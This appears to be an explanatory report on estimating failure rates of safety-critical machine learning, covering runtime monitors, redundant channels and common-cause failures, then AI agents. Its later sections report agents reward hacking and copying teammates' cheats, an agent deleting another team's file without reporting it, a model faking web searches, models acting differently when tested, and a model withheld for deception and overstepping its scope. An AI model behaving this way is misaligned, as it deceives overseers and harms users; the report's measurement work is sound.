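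No list of conditions is complete. Kläs and colleagues recognised this and reserved part of their budget for use outside the intended scope. A combined estimate like the one in *CUBICS* gives no weight to unlisted conditions. A test on random encounters still counts failures in those conditions, so developers need the average rate from such a test as well as the separate rate for each listed condition.

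## How far added safety measures lower the failure rate

When a network fails too often, its developers can leave it unchanged and add a runtime monitor, which flags outputs that the vehicle should not trust, or a second channel, which does the same job as the network by a different method. In a fault tree, engineers multiply the network's failure rate by that of the added component, so two mediocre components can appear to make a very safe system. The result is correct only if the rate they use for the added component is how often it fails on the inputs where the network also fails.

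### What a monitor removes and what it costs

If a network fails at a rate p and a monitor catches a share c of the failures (its diagnostic coverage), the rate of uncaught failures is

p · (1 − c)

Suppose a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and a monitor catches 90 of the misses. The rate of uncaught misses falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If the monitor also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct detections, it raises 495 false alarms, so about 85% of its alarms are false.

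A monitor that flags 40% of all outputs at random also catches about 40% of the failures, so c means little without the share of outputs flagged, a. A better test is the failure rate among the outputs that the monitor accepts:

p · (1 − c) / (1 − a)

For the random monitor this is still p.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the normal approach. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and texture with those of the training images. The third flags values inside the network that are unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never processed. The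 shares in the table are derived from these results.

| Monitor | Images flagged | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch nearly half of the errors, about as many as three independent monitors would. But they also reject 39% of the images that the network got right, and the network's error rate on the images they accept is only slightly lower than it was without monitoring. The position and image-statistics monitors predict errors hardly better than chance, although the position monitor is meant to keep the aircraft within its operating domain rather than to predict errors. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for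 safety-critical use.

They then tested two of the monitors on deliberately degraded images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor of internal values caught 6% of these errors, compared with 20% on clean images. The monitor of image statistics flagged every noisy image, but with a moderate frosted blur it caught 16% of the errors while flagging 19% of all images, which is worse than chance.

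### Two channels and their common causes

Suppose a camera network and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But some causes, such as heavy rain, can defeat both. If a share β of each channel's misses has such a common cause, the probability of a joint miss is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 0.1, this is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent channels. The common cause accounts for 99% of the joint misses, so adding a third channel that fails in the same rain would lower their rate by almost nothing.

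*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes taking a majority vote among three sensing systems that use different technologies. If each system fails with probability p, and any two fail together at most k times as often as independent systems would, the vote fails with probability at most 3kp². In the rain example, k is about 100, so this upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. The benefit of the vote therefore depends on how small engineers can keep k.

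Developing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. The same happens when AI models write the programs. The paper cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five such programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected from independent ones. Shared weaknesses can also be hard to recognise. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports on 34 partly correct programs for one problem that failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same faulty reasoning.

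For neural networks, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between failures on simple tasks such as recognising letters. Even networks with separate training data and different designs had a correlation close to 0.6. The probability that two equally good networks fail together is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.6, both fail in about 6 of 10,000 cases, so the second network removes only 40% of the failures. The correlation might be different for pedestrian detectors or for networks that fail so rarely. Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to have uncorrelated failures, but each network then became worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more effectively, though still not enough to match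 independent channels.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to count the errors that detectors shared, including both misses and false detections. One detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects. It and a second detector were both wrong on 9.6%, and five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4%. If all five had been as good as the first and failed independently, two would have both been wrong on 3.8% and all five on 0.03%. Detectors with similar designs shared more errors. Two from the YOLO family were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the least similar pair. When one detector ran on five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the middle, 9.7% of errors were common to all five.

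These figures are the best that any voting rule could achieve. If the car accepts every object that at least one detector reports, it misses fewer pedestrians but also brakes for every detector's false positives. If it requires all detectors to agree, it brakes for fewer false positives but misses every pedestrian that any detector misses.

### The Bremen study of freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a study led from the University of Bremen, carries the multiplication further than any other study described so far. The researchers examine whether cameras alone could detect obstacles for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate at one such failure per 10 million hours, the limit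 for SIL 3, because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

The design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing and has its own camera, processor and power supply. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. A final voter brakes the train unless all three modules agree, so a train runs into an unreported obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

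The fault tree for one module has the missed obstacle at the top. One branch covers cases where the channels disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly. Another covers both channels failing at once, through their cameras or their image recognition. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the conventional software and the hardware contain no remaining design faults, because developers would build them to SIL 4. They also expect at least one channel to detect when fog or snow has spoiled its image, and the train then stops.

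Counting a neural network's misses on random images takes too many images when misses are rare, so the developers first sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Any image in a class could change gradually into any other without changing the network's answer. The developers then draw random images from a large database of obstacles until every class has come up. Working out how many draws this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem. With ten equally common classes, it takes about 29 draws on average. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and start again.

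The last step is to assume one more kind of obstacle, which the network never recognises, and to keep drawing test images until they would almost certainly have included it. This brings back the problem the method was meant to avoid, because a kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 obstacles still has a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000 draws, as in the zero-failure rule. The classes help developers check that the test covers everything the network has learned, but they don't reduce the number of images needed to find what it hasn't learned. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops the test further and adds an upper confidence limit for the error rate.

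Neither channel is very good on its own. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that no current method misses fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they assume 4% for their example. They also assume that a train encounters an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day. The calculation is then short:

- both channels of a module miss: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- one module fails: 0.0016 × 2/24 per hour, or about 1.3 in 10,000 hours (the paper prints 0.6, apparently a slip)
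- all three modules fail: 0.0016³ × 2/24 per hour, or about 3.4 in 10 billion hours

The result is almost 300 times better than the limit requires, but it depends on the channels failing independently. Raising 0.04 to the sixth power assumes that an obstacle that five channels have missed is no harder than any other for the sixth. The following table keeps all the paper's other numbers and varies the share of module failures that affect all three modules at once.

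| Module failures with a cause common to all three | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the SIL 3 limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 in 10 billion | 1/290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 100 million | 1/7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 10 million | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 in 1 million | 13 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 in 100,000 | 130 times |

The system exceeds its hazard rate limit if more than about 1 in 1,300 module failures has a common cause. Dependence between the two channels in each module can also push it over the limit. With the correlation of 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured, the hazard rate would be 12 times the limit even if the three modules were fully independent.

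Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence. For each image, they find the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, then use a standard statistical test to check whether the two sets are related. This is a poor substitute for counting joint misses. Two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a good pair. It could also accept a bad pair, for example if one channel relies on outlines and the other on colours, and both miss a grey boulder on grey gravel.

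The SIL 3 limit allows the whole system to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Under the zero-failure rule, confirming this by counting joint misses directly would require the system to detect 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. The study reports no test of a real network, on familiar or unfamiliar obstacles. It shows what redundancy could achieve if the channels were independent, which is useful for choosing a design, but its conclusion that such a system is "already certifiable today" is too strong. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the existing railway standard, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so they would have to certify the obstacle detection under a newer standard, ANSI/UL 4600.

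### Guiding an aircraft along a taxiway

The Bremen study treats each obstacle as a single event, but an aircraft that steers by camera makes a new decision every moment, and one wrong estimate rarely takes it off the taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of steering for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing.

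They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities measured on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 67.5% of images correctly, 30.4% as a turn to the left and 2.1% as a turn to the right. They combined the table with simple models of the steering and the aircraft's movement. A program called a model checker then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

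The runtime guard consists of rules about values inside the network. The researchers extracted these rules from a separate set of 5,554 images by looking for values that accompanied large errors. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. The guard discarded 34% of the images with a wrong heading and 11% of those with a correct one, which lowered the share of wrong headings among the accepted images from 30% to 24%.

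The effect on the aircraft is larger. The paper shows the results as curves, but the published model gives these probabilities for the first three steering decisions, starting from the centre line.

| Event within three decisions | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turning too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard removes only a fifth of the heading errors that remain in use, but it halves both risks. This is because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several wrong decisions, and the guard makes each one less likely. Both rates are still far too high for an airport. The model is also coarse, with five positions and three headings.

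The largest weakness is again the assumption of independence. The model draws a new random error at each decision and a new random result each time the guard checks an image, so with 17.9% of images rejected, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If successive images fail together, as they may with Pai's runway signs, the aircraft would abort much more often than calculated. It would also repeat the same steering mistake more often, which could take it off the taxiway.

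Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the guard on images that they had not used to find its rules, so the share of errors it caught, 34%, is a fair estimate for similar images. They assume that images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. If the test images contained no snow, for example, the results can't show whether the rules would catch errors in snow.

### Monitors that change the risk estimate during a journey

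A fault tree gives one probability of failure for the whole life of a system. Other models update the probability while a vehicle is moving. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model for a platoon, a line of automated cars that closely follow a lead vehicle. A network reads speed limit signs, and a monitor called SafeML compares the colours of each image with those of the training images for the reported sign and flags the reading if they differ too much.

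The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, along with the car's speed, its distance from the next car and the quality of its sensors. The model calculates a probability for each of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the neural network, in which the car should switch to a simpler form of cruise control. In one typical case, the probability of the critical state is 54% with the flag and 4% without it. The flag can therefore change the car's behaviour even when its speed and distance look normal.

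These percentages depend on the probabilities that the researchers put into the diagram, but they don't report the overall share of errors the monitor catches or its false alarm rate to support them. With measured rates, the calculation would be simple. Suppose the network misreads 2% of signs, and the monitor flags 90% of the misread signs and 10% of the others. A flagged reading then has a 16% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 0.2% chance. If the monitor caught only half of the misread signs, an unflagged reading would have a 1.1% chance of being wrong, which is not much better than the 2% without a monitor.

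Arshadizadeh and colleagues tested SafeML on a few signs from the same German collection that supplied the training images. The monitor flagged eight of the ten cases in their table, including two that the network had read correctly. They admit that it sometimes fails to flag a misread sign. One of the signs it caught was in a very dark image, the kind of difference that a comparison of colours should find. A sticker that misleads the network on a well-lit sign might change the colours very little, and they did not test such a case.

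Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, report the share of a network's failures that a monitor caught. Their method, FAME, turns a written safety requirement into a monitor, a small program that checks the network's outputs as they arrive. In their example, the network must detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenes in a driving simulator and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden people. The network broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult scenes, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes.

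Because there were only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the monitor catches runs from about 79% to 99%. Catching 93.5% of failures would reduce them by a factor of 15, but catching 79% would reduce them by a factor of only 5. Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenes, which would be about two false alarms an hour if a scene lasted a minute. They give no false alarm count for the 69 difficult scenes in which the network met the requirement, where false alarms seem more likely.

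The failures in this test also suited the monitor unusually well, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the same requirement that the monitor checks. In both failures it missed, the network detected the pedestrian but confidently classified the person as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true answer is available, but a car on the road would need another sensor to check it. Such a monitor may have just as much trouble with a pedestrian whom the network never detects, since it has no earlier detection to compare with. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) states more generally that a monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of that channel's errors.

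*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports on a monitor that reads values inside the network controlling a real robot. In a task with cups, the monitor caught 8 of 14 failed attempts (57%), but the rate differed between familiar and unfamiliar failures. It caught all six that failed at the second cup but none of the four that failed at the first, because those four stopped before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned.

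### Giving a measure credit in a fault tree

To enter a monitor in a fault tree, engineers need the probability that it stays silent when the network is wrong:

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(monitor silent, given that the network fails)

The monitor's average performance on all images doesn't show how often it fails when the network has failed. Risk models often use assumed values for such conditional probabilities. In some of its experiments, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) sets the probability that a car's driving software and safety monitors fail after a perception failure at 1 in 1,000, without a measurement to support it.

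The conditional probability that a monitor misses a network failure also changes with the operational profile. The invented pedestrian network fails in 1% of encounters by day, 4% at night and 30% in fog. If a monitor catches 90% of the failures by day and at night but only 20% in fog, it catches 70% of all failures where fog accounts for 2% of encounters, and 43% in the town where fog accounts for 10%. Engineers should therefore measure a monitor's miss rate separately for each condition, just as they measure the network's failure rate.

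To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of a network's failures, engineers need to test it on 29 failures and see it catch them all. For 99%, it has to catch all of 299. If the network fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 299 failures takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the network and monitor as one system against the combined limit of 1 in 100,000 would take as many. A second channel takes no less testing to verify. Showing that two channels fail together at most once in a million encounters takes 3 million encounters without a joint failure, unless the engineers assume part of what they are trying to show.

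Engineers can produce failures much faster by adding fog or noise to recorded images or by using a simulator, but the share of failures a monitor catches in such a test applies only to the kinds of failures they produced. On the evidence so far, a cautious engineer would assume that the FAME monitor catches 79% of failures instead of 93.5%, and that it catches none of the failures in which the network mistakes a pedestrian for a statue.

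## Failure rates of general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed operating domain, whereas obstacle detectors and runway alerts do one job in surroundings that engineers can describe. One customer may ask a model for a recipe, while another lets it repair a bank's software. The developer can't list all these uses or say how often each will occur, so the model's average failure rate depends even more on the mix of inputs than a pedestrian detector's does.

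An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. An agent fails when it does something unwanted during a run, which is one attempt at a task. Researchers have often measured reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which the agent passes the automatic check on its work without doing the work as intended. For example, an agent that has to write a program may write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

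Unlike detectors, these models also fail at random. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, so the same request can lead to an honest run today and a cheating one tomorrow. In Pai's sum for the probability of failure, the term that was either 0 or 1 becomes a probability p(x), the chance that the model fails on input x:

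P(failure) = Σ p(x) · P(x)

### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

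| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates depend on the choice of scenarios. A model could average 0.8% by cheating in 0.8% of the runs of every scenario, or by cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose tasks resemble that scenario would see 25 times the published rate. If Gray Swan added 25 scenarios in which no model cheats, every rate in the table would halve.

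Running the same scenarios more times would not solve this problem. If a model cheated in none of the 25, the zero-failure rule would only show that it cheats in fewer than about 11% of real tasks, even if the scenarios were a random sample of those tasks. With different scenarios, a model at 0.8% would probably still cheat much less often than one at 62.8%, but the order of two models at 0.8% and 1.1% might change.

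Small changes in a prompt's wording can also greatly change the measured failure rate. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would evaluate its ability to play. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" with an instruction to rely on its own thinking, and the model used the program in none of 5 attempts. Even with so few attempts, the 95% upper bound for the second rate is 45%, far below the 100% observed with the first prompt. Hoang also doubts that the original behaviour was cheating, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. A cheating rate therefore needs a stated definition of cheating, just as a miss rate needs a matching rule.

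### Finding the cheats

Testers who have a definition of cheating still have to detect it. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), people and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. The benchmark instead builds known loopholes into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is reliable, but only for those loopholes.

*Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes how hard it is to find cheating in ordinary records. Researchers at Meta collected 169 runs with cheating, of which 41 were genuine and 128 contained cheats the researchers had inserted. A run contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the tested models at finding these commands, with an F1 score of 64.88. F1 combines precision and recall, and a monitor would score about 65 if it found 65% of the cheating commands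 and 35% of the commands it flagged were innocent. Noticing that a run contains a cheat should be easier than finding the exact command.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts cheating with an automatic monitor and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat that its tool found. It also warns that its figures reflect what the tool detected and do not measure a model's behavior in absolute terms. Without human confirmation, a measured rate may not be a lower bound, because the monitor may also flag honest runs. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, and a monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of honest runs. The monitor would flag about 1.6% of all runs, twice the true rate, and most of the flagged runs would be honest.

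The rate also gives every cheat equal weight. According to The Decoder, the British institute warns that as models become more capable, their cheats may be harder to detect and do more harm, so the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same.

### Right once and right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Testers can be stricter and count a question as passed only if the model answers it correctly in all of several tries.

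How far a score falls under this stricter rule depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time on single tries. If it has a 3% chance of error on every question, it will get only 86% of questions right five times in a row. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will still score 97%. Both models get the same single-try score, but a user could avoid the second one's errors by learning which questions it gets wrong.

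One success on a very hard problem is good evidence of the hardest work a model can do. How reliably it does easy work matters more for safety, and repeated runs can reveal this. Faisal reports only five runs for each variant in Gray Swan's tests, a small number for this purpose. An agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs on a task would complete five runs without cheating about a third of the time.

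### Agents that see each other's work

Developers often let several agents work together, which can change how often each one fails. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to write code for specific tests and to report any task they could not complete.

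When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code that labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

A rate measured on single agents is therefore a poor predictor of how often agents in a team cheat. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the record they all then read has a 69% chance of containing at least one cheat. With Vaid's rates of 94% and 4%, roughly 66% of the agents would cheat in the second round on average, compared with 27% in a team of four. The accepted cheat acts as a common cause, like heavy rain that makes a camera and a radar fail at the same time.

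Vaid's real teams started from a higher rate, with 33% of the agents cheating in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

The experiments also tested safety measures, including an AI reviewer that rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With the warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems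 accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. With one cheater planted at the start, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so even a rate measured in a team may not hold for another task.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, used one OpenAI model in 14 of the 17 experiments, and gave the agents only programming problems with a faulty test. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore 3.5%, slightly below the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured for the same model in other scenarios. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats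 far more often than an OpenAI model did, so neither company's models are more resistant in every setting.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can rely less on invented scenarios by testing a new model on what people asked the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew conversations at random from recent use, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted the unwanted replies. The old conversations serve as an estimate of the operational profile, although the sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

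The method also helps address the risk that a model, unlike a pedestrian detector, recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

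Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Across this and earlier models, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases where they could compare it with a test on deliberately difficult prompts. The test was correct in 54% of those cases. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

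The largest error was an underestimate, which is more dangerous than an overestimate. It concerned an unwanted behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

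Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the model's randomness to learn more from each test. A query that produces a harmless answer in one test may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, the p(x) in the sum above. For one specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each piece of that answer, without waiting for the model to produce it.

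Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look only at the ten highest scores in the test. The statistics of extreme values suggests that, at the upper end, the score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

ln(1/n) = a · ψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b describe the line through the ten points. Extending the line gives a forecast for many more queries. If we write p as 1 in 10ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. In an invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the rest are forecasts.

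| Number of queries | k | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answer here. According to the forecast, though, the worst of a million queries could produce one if someone repeated it a few hundred times. Small probabilities also add up across queries. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

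Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on generated queries to Claude models about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Even an error of a factor of ten is as wide as a whole safety integrity level, so developers can use such a forecast as a warning of a problem but can hardly use it to show that a model meets a strict limit.

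The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the source changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

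In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. Withholding a model is the most complete way to restrict its use, and it works even if nobody knows what caused the failures.

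Ray gives no number for the bar. Comparing a model with its predecessor resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. That rule works if people already accept the old system's risk, which is less clear for a model that has been in use for a few months.

Other figures from OpenAI are not limits either. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as an earlier model, but the lower rate may still be too high. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT conversations. They chose this figure because it was a rate they could detect, not because of how much harm is tolerable.

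An engineer would derive the acceptable failure rate from the harm a failure causes. This is difficult for a general-purpose model because the same cheat can be trivial in a hobby project and disastrous in a hospital. It is easier for a company that uses the model for one purpose. Suppose the company's agents complete 1,000 coding tasks a day, its reviewers catch 90% of cheats, and it can tolerate one uncaught cheat in 30 days. The agents may then cheat in at most 1 of 3,000 runs. A model that cheated in 0.8% of the company's runs would cheat 24 times as often as this limit allows. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets the limit, the company would need 9,000 independent runs of its own tasks without a cheat. If the agents can read each other's accepted work, their runs are not independent, and the company would have to test whole teams of agents.
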